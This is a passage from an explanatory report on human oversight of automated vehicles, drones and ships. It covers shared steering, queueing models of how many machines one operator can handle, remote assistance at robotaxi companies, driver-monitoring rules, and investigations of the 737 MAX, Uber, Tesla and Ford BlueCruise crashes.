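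The comparison between fixed and adaptive guidance is flawed because the two differed in average strength. Fixed guidance had 25 percent of the strength needed to change lanes automatically. Adaptive guidance ranged from 100 percent with no grip to zero at maximum grip, and drivers used only about 7 percent of their maximum grip. Adaptive guidance was therefore at about 93 percent strength on average, nearly four times as strong as fixed guidance. Its better results for distracted drivers may come from this extra strength rather than from adapting to their grip.

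*Driver Steering Intention Prediction for Human-Machine Shared Systems of Intelligent Vehicles* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) appears to use data from the same experiment, since the number of men and women and their driving experience match. Its neural network predicts a driver's steering force up to a sixth of a second ahead. A motor could use these predictions to ease off before a conflict with the driver develops, but the paper adds no independent evidence on how well guidance works for distracted drivers.

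Newer work also adjusts the automation's share of control to the driver. *Optimizing safety and comfort for distracted drivers via adaptive shared control* (Liao, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller path errors, but only in simulations with a model of distracted driving. *Personalized Shared Control for Automated Vehicles Considering Driving Capability and Styles* (2024) describes a system that gives the automation a larger share when driving capability is weak. The system was tried with 18 drivers.

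*Evaluating Shared Control in Real-World Conditions* (2026) tests the idea in a real car. A driver monitor switches the steering between ordinary power assistance, shared control and full automation. The paper reports a lower risk of leaving the lane and more attentive drivers.

That system intervenes when someone is driving manually, and the Tokyo participants also had their hands on the wheel from the start. A driver who has been reading a book first has to take hold of the wheel and understand what is happening on the road, so these results may not apply to a handover.

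### When the average of two safe plans is unsafe

Averaging can fail even if both driver and automation have good plans, as Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, argues. Suppose a car has to pass at least 2 metres to one side of an obstacle. The driver plans to pass 2.5 metres to the left and the automation 2.5 metres to the right. If the car follows the weighted average of these paths, its distance to the right of the obstacle's centre is:

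$$2.5a - 2.5(1-a) = 5a - 2.5 \text{ metres}$$

The car gets past only if *a* is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. If *a* falls steadily from 1 to 0 during a transfer, it is between those values 80 percent of the time.

Trautman's criticism covers haptic control, and the spring model supports him, since two equal and opposite pulls leave the wheel straight. But a driver who feels the motor pulling the other way can push harder or steer that way too if there is time.

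Bhardwaj and colleagues placed obstacles on the centreline of a simulated road, so cars could pass on either side. Their automation took the current steering angle into account to reduce conflicts with the driver. Even so, combining driver and automation occasionally led to collisions with obstacles that both could detect. One possible explanation is that the two chose different sides.

A designer could have the car ignore any driver input that the automation predicts will cause a collision. This would deal with the startled driver, but Trautman points out that it could leave the car stuck when merging into heavy traffic. The driver may know from eye contact that another motorist is making room, while the automation finds no route that is safe enough and overrides the driver.

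His remedy, generalized shared control, considers several possible plans for the driver, the car and the surrounding traffic. It estimates the probability of each combination and chooses the most likely one:

$$(h, r, f)^{*} = \arg\max_{h,r,f}\; p(h, r, f \mid \text{observations})$$

The letters *h*, *r* and *f* stand for the driver's intended path, the car's path and the traffic's paths. In a simplified version of the obstacle example, suppose the automation assigns a probability of 0.6 to passing on the right and 0.4 to passing on the left. Judging from the driver's steering, the probability that the driver wants to go left is 0.9. If we allow only combinations in which the two agree, left scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and right scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the car goes left instead of taking the average.

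If a startled driver jerks the wheel toward oncoming traffic, the car ignores the input because it matches none of the automation's plans. In the merging example, the car keeps some unlikely merging plans under consideration, and the driver's steering can lead it to choose one of them.

Trautman supports his case with theorems from earlier work and thought experiments, not tests on drivers. The theorems show that the method is optimal for a given model, but engineers have to approximate the probabilities. Perception errors are also a problem. If the automation wrongly detects an obstacle on the left, it may have no plan for going left and so ignore a driver who has good reason to go that way.

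### Keeping hands on the wheel

A driver who is already holding the wheel can respond without reaching for it. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether this helps when the driver or the automation misses an obstacle. Eleven people drove past ten obstacles per run, two of them invisible to the driver and another two invisible to the automation. The researchers compared haptic control with two alternatives, a button for taking over and automation that intervened when it predicted a collision.

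The button worked worst when the automation missed an obstacle, and automatic intervention worked worst when the driver could not see one. Haptic control worked best overall. An invisible obstacle is a reasonable stand-in for a brief lapse in attention, but these drivers were otherwise attentive and knew they would miss some obstacles.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied silent failures with 24 drivers. In each automated trial, the car overtook other vehicles and at some point steered toward a motorcyclist without warning. With haptic control, the driver and the automation steered together throughout. With traded control, even light pressure on the wheel gave the driver full control, and the automation gradually resumed steering after the driver eased off for more than a second.

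Drivers reacted sooner with haptic control and kept a longer minimum time to collision. The reaction times are not fully comparable because the researchers detected the driver's response differently in each mode. Time to collision does not have this problem, but the difference was smaller, at about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers did not deliberately vary attention, and participants knew that the automation might fail.

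One drawback of shared steering is that the driver and motor can push against each other. The more this happened, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. Better design can reduce this conflict. In *MPC-Based Haptic Shared Steering System*, 19 people at Toyota Motor Europe tried a controller that adjusted its share of the steering. It caused less conflict than a commercial lane-keeping system and followed the path more accurately.

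Sharing control can also make responsibility unclear. One of George and colleagues' participants felt less responsible when the motor seemed to force a manoeuvre, and another felt less responsible under traded control because their hands were off the wheel. Averaging the two steering commands could also send the car into an obstacle along a path that neither the driver nor the automation planned.

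Drivers may also come to rely on the motor. In the Tokyo experiment, distracted drivers tended to hold the wheel more loosely with fixed guidance than when steering alone, although the difference fell short of statistical significance. The looser grip could mean that drivers were cooperating sensibly with the guidance or that they were starting to become complacent. The experiments with silent failures and invisible obstacles were too short to show which, and failures came too often for drivers to get used to reliable help.

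If a Level 3 driver has been reading, shared steering can help only after they take hold of the wheel, so the car still needs a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

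## One operator supervising several machines

Unlike a driver, who has one car to attend to, an operator in a control room may supervise several drones, ships or robotaxis. While helping one machine, the operator is inattentive to the others, so a request can go unanswered even if the operator is awake and working hard. The formula for missed handovers includes being busy with another machine as an additional attention state, which becomes more likely as the number of machines grows.

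### Neglect time and interaction time

The usual estimate of how many machines one person can handle needs two measurements. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level. The number of machines is then:

$$N = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If each machine runs unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help, the operator can help six others while one runs, so one person can handle seven machines.

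This works only if the machines take turns perfectly and the operator notices every request at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

$$N = \frac{NT}{IT + W_Q + W_{SA}} + 1$$

*W*_Q is the time a machine waits in a queue while the operator deals with others. *W*_SA is the time it waits because the operator has lost situation awareness and does not realise it needs help. If the two add up to 20 seconds per interaction, capacity falls from seven machines to three.

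The revised formula counts the time a machine waits as time the operator spends working on it. That is reasonable when the operator has failed to notice a request. But a machine in a queue waits because the operator is helping another one, so the formula counts that time twice. Waiting time also depends on the number of machines, so a designer cannot choose a waiting time first and calculate the fleet size from it. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result only as a rough upper limit.

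### Requests that arrive at random

A standard queueing model, originally developed for mechanics tending factory machines, calculates the waiting time from the number of machines. Here the neglect and interaction times vary at random around the same averages of 60 and 10 seconds, and the operator notices every request and answers them in order of arrival.

| Machines | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests that wait more than 20 s |
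|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 3 s | 5% |
| 5 | 64% | 8 s | 15% |
| 7 | 81% | 16 s | 32% |
| 10 | 96% | 35 s | 65% |

Seven machines no longer look manageable if the operator has to answer each request within 20 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. This operator passes that threshold between five and six machines. The revised formula is slightly stricter. With four machines, the average wait is 5.4 seconds, for which the formula gives a maximum of 4.9 machines. With five, the wait rises to 8.2 seconds and the maximum falls to 4.3, so the limit is four machines.

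With three machines, queueing accounts for only about 3 seconds of waiting. If the machines wait 20 seconds on average, the operator must be failing to notice most of them promptly, and working faster would not help much.

The model also assumes that the operator works at a constant speed. If each interaction instead takes 15 seconds whenever at least two other machines are waiting, the average wait hardly changes with three machines but nearly doubles with seven, from 16 to 30 seconds. This is because slower work lengthens the queue, which slows the operator further.

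A modeller can also let the speed depend on how busy the operator has been lately. Let *b* be 1 while the operator is working and 0 while they are idle. Recent workload *x* then follows:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{b - x}{\tau}$$

The constant *τ* sets how quickly earlier work stops mattering. In an invented example, the interaction time is 10 + 40(*x* − 0.6)² seconds, so the operator needs 10 seconds at a workload of 0.6, about 15 at 0.95 and 24 after a long time with nothing to do. Real values would have to come from experiments. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) likewise adapts the capacity estimate into a model that changes over time.

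Operators can shorten the average wait by sharing one queue. If ten operators each look after their own five machines, the average wait is 8 seconds. If the same ten people answer requests from all 50 machines, it drops to about half a second, because somebody is nearly always free. But whoever answers may know nothing about the machine, so each interaction may take longer.

### Which request comes first

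When requests queue, somebody has to decide their order. Suppose three robotaxis request help within a second of each other. One is parked at a closed kerb and needs 60 seconds of help, one is stuck in a traffic lane and needs 20, and one needs a 5-second confirmation at a dark traffic light. The penalty for each second of delay is 10 for the car in the lane and 1 for each of the others.

| Order | Wait at kerb | Wait in lane | Wait at light | Total penalty |
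|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 0 s | 60 s | 80 s | 680 |
| Shortest task first | 25 s | 5 s | 0 s | 75 |
| Highest penalty per second of work first | 25 s | 0 s | 20 s | 45 |

The best order here ranks the cars by penalty rate divided by the time each one needs. Software could also delay less urgent requests until the operator's recent workload has fallen.

These rules treat the requests as independent, but one request may depend on another. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some robotaxis blocked others. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. If the car in the lane is blocking the car at the light, the operator has to free the car in the lane first.

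### Testing the capacity estimate with drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in an experiment with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences, in two 30-minute sessions. One session had 7 events that forced a change of plan, and the other had 13.

The participants had one of four kinds of help with the schedule:

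- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a coloured timeline
- the timeline, plus computer recommendations for avoiding busy periods
- the timeline, plus automatic arming and firing unless the operator objected within 30 seconds

Lost awareness caused most of the waiting, 63 percent in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. On average, it accounted for 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 82 for interactions and 35 for queues. Typically, an operator forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area.

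Cummings and Mitchell had expected people with the recommendations to lose relatively little awareness, because they would be constantly involved. In the harder session, these people lost more awareness than those with automatic firing, and their drones queued for longer. They had fixated on improving the schedule, so the software meant to spread out their work also competed for their attention. It solved one conflict at a time and sometimes created another.

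Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the kind of help. The smallest drop, 36 percent, was for automatic firing, where people only had to veto the computer's actions, so even they sometimes missed a drone that needed them. Unlike the original formula, the revised one also reflected the difficulties of the group that received recommendations.

This is good evidence that waiting matters, but it is a weak test of the capacity estimate. Everyone supervised four drones, so the experiment could not show whether performance collapses at the number the formula gives. Cummings and Mitchell also tested the estimates on the same sessions they used to calculate them. Only three people tried each kind of help, and the overall difference in lost awareness between the four groups was not statistically significant.

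Another weakness is that the measure of lost awareness could have included time that operators spent thinking before they touched the mouse, because the software recorded lost awareness when a drone had a problem and the operator was taking no action.

### Too little to do

Reliable machines can leave the operator idle for long periods. Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom and complacency reduce situation awareness, just as overload does, and that an operator may take from seconds to minutes to realise that a machine needs help. An operator who watches screens for hours also faces the decline in vigilance that Mackworth found.

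Under the original formula, this weakness looks like extra capacity. If neglect time rises from 60 seconds to an hour, the estimate rises from 7 machines to 361. But an operator who supervises one such machine has something to do only about once an hour, and may be slow to notice when the machine needs attention. If noticing takes five minutes, the revised estimate is about 13 machines.

The recent-workload model can also represent boredom. With *τ* set to ten minutes, half an hour without a request reduces a workload of 0.6 to 0.03, and the invented rule then gives an interaction time of 23 seconds instead of 10. In this model, adding a few machines could make a bored operator faster but would slow down a busy one.

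### Supervising ships

Remote centres for autonomous ships mostly assign one operator to each vessel, although the industry expects that one person will supervise many. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) knew of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions.

In a controlled study by Veitch and colleagues (2024), operators performed worse with three vessels than with one. Takeovers also suffered when operators had less time, for example 20 seconds instead of 60, and poor decision support compounded the problem. From first experiments on highly automated inland vessels, Shyshova and colleagues (2024) concluded that takeovers could take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

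On conventional merchant ships, recovery may take minutes, according to a survey by Wróbel and colleagues (2025). That estimate includes the walk to the controls, so it does not show how quickly someone already at a remote desk would respond. In the same survey, the estimated time available in hazardous situations was several minutes, with wide variation.

Christensen and colleagues try to extend the time that a vessel can safely wait for an operator's help. Their software sends a camera image to an AI model that can interpret pictures. The model chooses one cautious movement from a set of paths over open water, or keeps the boat where it is, and an operator can override it at once with a joystick. They tested the software on only one vessel. Their handover study was formative and focused on the design of the operator's display, so it cannot establish how many ships one person can supervise.

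### Who answers when a robotaxi asks for help

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they help their driverless vehicles remotely. All seven, including the driverless lorry company Aurora (2026), replied with letters describing what their remote staff can do.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Texas, Pennsylvania |
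| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | Michigan |
| Motional | Suggest or approve paths | Nevada |
| Nuro | Give limited advice | United States |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive slowly | Texas, California |
| Waymo | Advise; prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Zoox | Advise and suggest paths | United States |

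Tesla is the clear exception because, according to its letter, it allows staff to drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h), starting from a standstill, after everything else has failed. Waymo's staff can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 miles per hour at fixed steering angles, but as of February the company had used this only in training.

Connection delay matters more for remote driving than for remote advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A Tesla at its maximum remote speed travels 1.3 metres in that time. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from abroad, while a full exchange with a member of staff takes seconds.

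Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest staffing figures. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Software assigns each request to a free agent with the right training, who then returns to the pool. Agents do not watch particular cars. A separate American team deals with collisions and other complex events.

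The ratio does not measure how much help the cars need. Waymo's fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty. If a request took 30 seconds, agents who were busy 70 percent of the time could answer one for every four miles of driving, while agents who were busy 10 percent of the time would answer one every 28 miles. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to Markey's office. Waymo argues that the raw number is misleading because its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers.

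A shared pool works well while requests are independent. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day, and some sent requests for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a concentrated spike in these requests created a backlog, and that delayed responses added to congestion. As a hypothetical example, 700 simultaneous requests of 30 seconds each would keep 70 agents busy for five minutes.

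Hiring enough staff for the worst day would leave many of them idle on other days. If a fleet normally keeps 5 agents busy but needs 50 in a power cut, 50 agents on duty would normally be busy 10 percent of the time. Zoox's letter describes a more flexible approach, in which the company monitors how busy its staff are and can call in more people, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

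Companies also differ in how long they expect people to stay alert. May Mobility's letter describes a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, and shifts of under eight hours. Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks. Tesla uses software to detect inattentive staff, and several companies restrict personal phones. The letters give no data on whether these precautions keep response times short.

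Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe on their own if nobody answers a request for help, for instance by pulling off the motorway. Motional's cars stop before they ask for help and stay stopped if staff cannot resolve the problem. A slow response then mainly delays the journey, unless the vehicle is blocking an ambulance or a busy lane.

Remote operators can also give wrong advice. The companies say their vehicles would reject unsafe suggestions, but Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A car can reject a path if it detects a cyclist there, but it is less able to catch a mistake about the uncertainty that triggered its request for help.

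Staff who respond only to requests also cannot be relied on to catch a silent failure. If a car's software wrongly interprets a situation with high confidence, the car sends no request, and nobody at Waymo is continuously watching it.

California lawmakers considered limiting how many vehicles one person could supervise. A California State Assembly analysis describes a version of a 2026 bill that set a ratio of one remote worker to five passenger vehicles. *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, from the Reason Foundation, a think tank that opposed the bill, criticises a one-to-three version for ignoring how often vehicles request help. The capacity formula supports that criticism, since one person might manage dozens of vehicles that rarely request help but only three that often do. To set a better limit, though, a regulator would need the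 request rates that the companies refused to disclose.

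## What safety rules assume about operators, and what crashes have shown

Safety rules for automated machines rest on guesses about their operators. A limit on how many vehicles one person may supervise, for example, rests on a guess about how quickly people respond. Each rule in effect contains a small model of how attentive the operator is, how long a response takes and what the machine does if none comes. Accident investigations have tested several of these models.

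### Pilots who respond at once

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to show how dangerous each possible fault would be, which depends partly on how the pilots respond. Testers therefore set the pilot's response in advance. When they check an autopilot fault in cruise, for example, the test pilot traditionally recognises the fault, waits three seconds and then corrects it. The delay represents a crew whose hands are off the controls.

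US guidance let aircraft makers assume that a pilot flying by hand "will take immediate action" to relieve any unusual force on the controls. Boeing relied on this assumption when it assessed MCAS, a new function on the 737 MAX. MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. If the pilots reversed the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

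In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then reviewed Boeing's assumptions. The table draws on the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

| What Boeing assumed | What the crews faced |
|---|---|
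| Pilots readily recognise the fault | The captain's control column was already shaking to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes |
| Pilots act immediately | The Ethiopian captain first used the trim switches to raise the nose about 12 seconds after MCAS began to push it down |
| Pilots follow a memorised procedure, which includes switching off the motor that moves the tail | The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 movements with the trim switches; the Ethiopian crew switched the motor off but apparently turned it back on |
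| The response takes no exceptional skill or strength | With the motor off, the Ethiopian crew still had to keep pulling on the column |

The 12 seconds may overstate the captain's delay, because he could have pulled on the column before he touched the switches. But Boeing's simulator tests had made the task easier than it was in flight. Boeing moved the tail without simulating the false sensor reading that caused the movement, so the test pilots didn't have to deal with the other alarms. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that, even then, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing rated the hazard "major", the second lowest of four grades.

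A third crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They switched the motor off, then back on, and when the problem returned they switched it off again and flew on by hand. A correct response was therefore possible, but each of the three crews responded differently, and Boeing's assessment had allowed for only one response.

Several alarms competed for these pilots' attention, and they had to work out which one mattered most, so they were not inattentive in the usual sense. Boeing had in effect set the chance of a late response close to zero in the formula for missed handovers. The pilots were the only fallback, and they did not respond as assumed. The NTSB asked regulators to make manufacturers consider every alert that a fault can cause, and to develop better ways of checking assumptions about pilots. A joint study by regulators and industry had pointed out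 in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error in a particular design.

### Ten seconds at Level 3

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, the kind of Level 3 system that lets a driver read on the motorway. Calinescu and colleagues used the version adopted in 2020, which applied at speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

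The regulation requires the driver to be available, which is a lower standard than being attentive. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened. The car also checks for signs of wakefulness, such as blinking, deliberate movements of the head or body, or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning. If the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request.

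A driver absorbed in a film, which Level 3 allows, still blinks and shifts in the seat and so passes the test. The test is meant to detect drivers who are asleep or have left the seat, so the time budget must be long enough for an absorbed driver to take over.

If nobody responds to the demand, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally at least ten seconds later. The invented driver from earlier missed 1.7 percent of requests with a ten-second budget. The regulation allows for such misses by requiring the car to make a controlled stop. The higher speed limit makes the ten seconds more demanding for the car, which travels 361 metres in that time at 130 km/h, compared with 167 metres at 60 km/h.

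The three periods can also add up. A driver who falls asleep just after passing the test might go undetected for 30 seconds, ignore a warning for 15 and then miss a 10-second demand. The car would have driven for 55 seconds, or about two kilometres at top speed, before it began to stop. That is acceptable only if the automation can drive safely for that long without help.

### Eyes and hands at Level 2

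UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver control assistance (Level 2). It requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, give separate warnings for each, and make the warnings more insistent if the driver does not respond. If the driver still does nothing, the car has to slow to a stop.

This stop is triggered only after the monitor has identified the driver as disengaged, so it does not protect against a silent failure during a lapse that the monitor misses or in the seconds before the first warning. The delay before that warning is therefore an important design choice.

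The EU also requires cars to warn distracted drivers during manual driving. The rule has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. Above 50 km/h, the car must warn a driver who has looked down and away from the road for 3.5 seconds. At lower speeds, the limit is 6 seconds.

Euro NCAP, which rates cars for buyers, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings. Its October 2025 protocol, for ratings from 2026, calls for a warning when a driver looks away for three seconds. It also classes a driver as distracted if repeated glances away add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

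A determined driver could still get round this rule by looking away for just under ten seconds in total, in glances of less than three seconds with brief looks at the road in between. Watching the road for two seconds would then restart the count. This driver might spend almost four fifths of the time looking elsewhere without a warning. The rule is still an improvement on the systems in some cars already on the road, as the Ford crashes showed.

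### The test operator in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself while an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the crash happened because the operator had been looking at her phone instead of monitoring the road. She looked up about a second before the impact.

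The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid harsh reactions to false alarms, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Their design relied on the operator to act in such a case but gave her no useful warning.

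Uber had removed a second employee from the car and expected the remaining operator to stay vigilant for hours on a familiar route. A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely checked the footage. Expected attention, detection and fallback therefore all failed in the same few seconds. The NTSB listed Uber's poor supervision and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

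### Steering force as a sign of attention

Tesla's early Autopilot judged attention by whether the driver applied force to the steering wheel, which doesn't show where the driver is looking. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reviews the board's earlier Level 2 investigations, which involved Teslas. In each, the board found that drivers had been inattentive because they relied too much on the automation. In one fatal crash, in Mountain View, California, the driver had been playing a game on his phone.

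In 2017, the board recommended that carmakers find a better measure than steering force. So far, five of the six companies it addressed have responded acceptably.

In 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in the US to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation in April 2024, concluding that Autopilot's monitoring had been too weak given how freely drivers could use the system. It then began to examine whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued.

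Detection is also in doubt for Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas in a September 2026 letter. He asked whether NHTSA had tested the monitoring with the cabin camera blocked, or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats to interfere with it.

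On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was on. If it was, the car failed to detect a sleeping driver or respond to a clearly marked closure.

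NHTSA has two open investigations into Full Self-Driving. One, begun in October 2025, concerns traffic violations and crashes. The other, which the agency escalated in March 2026, covers about 3.2 million vehicles and examines whether the system detects when glare or dust limits what its cameras can see, and whether it warns the driver. A system that cannot detect this will fail without warning the driver, however good its driver monitoring is.

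### Two Ford crashes

Ford's BlueCruise avoided some of these weaknesses. It allowed hands-free driving only on approved motorways and used a camera to monitor the driver's eyes. In early 2024, Mustang Mach-E cars using it hit stationary vehicles at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia without the drivers or the cars braking, and three people died.

The NTSB compared the Ford monitor with Euro NCAP's requirements:

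| | Ford cars in the crashes | Euro NCAP requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous look away before a warning | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short glances | Not counted | 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the steering wheel | Mistaken for a look at the road | Must be detected |

Under Ford's rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without a warning. The San Antonio driver, who was following directions to a charging station, did something similar in the last five seconds before the crash. He looked at the car's central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitor classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

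AttenD's two-second buffer, described earlier, would have run out at least 2.3 seconds before the impact. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 77 metres in that time, which is hardly enough for a driver to react and stop. To prevent this crash, a warning would have had to come earlier and change what the driver did next.

BlueCruise warned the driver 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. A three-second limit would have triggered the second warning two to five seconds earlier, but he might still have gone back to the screen. His repeated glances could also have triggered Euro NCAP's ten-second rule, unless he looked at the road for two full seconds between the warnings, which the published data do not show. The monitor worked until the last five seconds, when detection clearly failed, but its earlier warnings had not kept his eyes on the road.

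In Philadelphia, the camera showed the driver facing the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. One image showed a rectangular object in her hand. When investigators had another person hold a phone at the top of the wheel, the monitor recorded every look at the phone as a look at the road. The driver had been drinking, which the monitor was not designed to detect. She was travelling at 72 mph (116 km/h) through roadworks with a limit of 45 mph (72 km/h).

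In both crashes, the driver was effectively the only protection against a stopped car ahead. Ford designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph (105 km/h) unless it had previously detected them moving. The sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking for them is dangerous. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit. A separate emergency braking system could respond at higher speeds, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to do so in conditions like those of the crashes.

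Time was also short, because another vehicle had swerved out of the lane just before each crash. The drivers who swerved avoided the stopped cars, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers. Attentive drivers evidently had just enough time to respond.

NHTSA opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024. In January 2025, it moved to an engineering analysis, which is required before it can order a recall. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes* gives the number of vehicles covered as 129,222. The NTSB, which can only recommend changes, asked Ford in March 2026 to count repeated glances, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise use and limit speeding more strictly.

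### Who was responsible?

One view is that the operator was responsible in each of the road crashes. The Level 2 drivers had a duty to watch the road, as Ford's manual stated, and the Uber operator was paid to watch it. Drivers ahead of both Fords avoided the stopped cars. The courts have also dealt mostly with individuals. The Uber operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company. The driver in Philadelphia faces charges of homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in 2026 that the case had no trial date.

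Critics reply that the lapses were foreseeable. With a hundred thousand cars on the road, a carmaker can be sure that some drivers will look at their phones, even if it cannot know which ones. Krishnamoorthi makes this argument in his letter when he asks for safeguards against "foreseeable misuse".

Foreseeability alone, however, is not enough to make a manufacturer responsible for a driver's lapse. Drunk driving in ordinary cars is foreseeable, and few people blame the manufacturer for it. The argument is stronger for automation because the product itself makes inattention more likely, so its designer has a stronger duty to detect it. The NTSB cites several studies of everyday driving in which people did more unrelated tasks at Level 2 than when driving manually. In one study, drivers did considerably more of these tasks with a newer system that steered for longer without interruption than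 with the same manufacturer's earlier version.

Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, describes how early road safety researchers tried to identify and punish the "accident prone driver" before the field turned to prevention. She concludes that the accident-prone driver is a myth, citing an Israeli study in which 82.6 percent of drivers who had accidents over about 20 years had only one, and 13.4 percent had two.

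If all drivers in this group had run the same risk, about 1.6 percent should have had three or more accidents, but about 4 percent did. Some drivers were apparently at higher risk, perhaps only because they drove more. Drivers with a single accident still accounted for about two thirds of all the accidents, so removing the drivers who had more than one would prevent only about a third. Better design could prevent some of the rest.

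The two views conflict less than they seem to, because courts decide whether a person broke a duty, while designers have to decide what will prevent the next crash. The Philadelphia driver could be guilty of a serious crime even though a lower speed limit in the software might have saved two lives. The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause in both Ford crashes and listed weaknesses in the automation among the contributing factors.

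Some disagreement remains over whether earlier warnings and lower speeds are worth the drawbacks. They inconvenience every driver, including attentive ones, and annoyed drivers may switch the system off. The answer depends partly on how often lapses in attention lead to crashes.

### Why crash reports cannot give failure rates

Investigators start from a crash and work backwards, so they see few of the lapses that ended harmlessly. Crash reports alone therefore can't show how much inattention raises the crash rate. Suppose that 90 percent of drivers in Level 2 crashes were inattentive. Inattention multiplies the crash rate by 36 if drivers are inattentive 20 percent of the time, but by only 2.25 if they are inattentive 80 percent of the time.

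The count of crashes is also incomplete. US carmakers have to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems, but they can report only those they learn of. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on a forum that Ford staff monitor. Differences between manufacturers' reported totals may therefore reflect how well they collect data more than how safe their cars are. The 43 videos of apparently sleeping Tesla drivers have the same problem, because nobody knows how many sleeping drivers went unfilmed.

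Important data may be missing after a crash. The San Antonio car had a module that should have stored images of the road and the state of the automation, but it recorded nothing about the crash. US rules do not require carmakers to record such data, while in the EU, recorders have to store the state of safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

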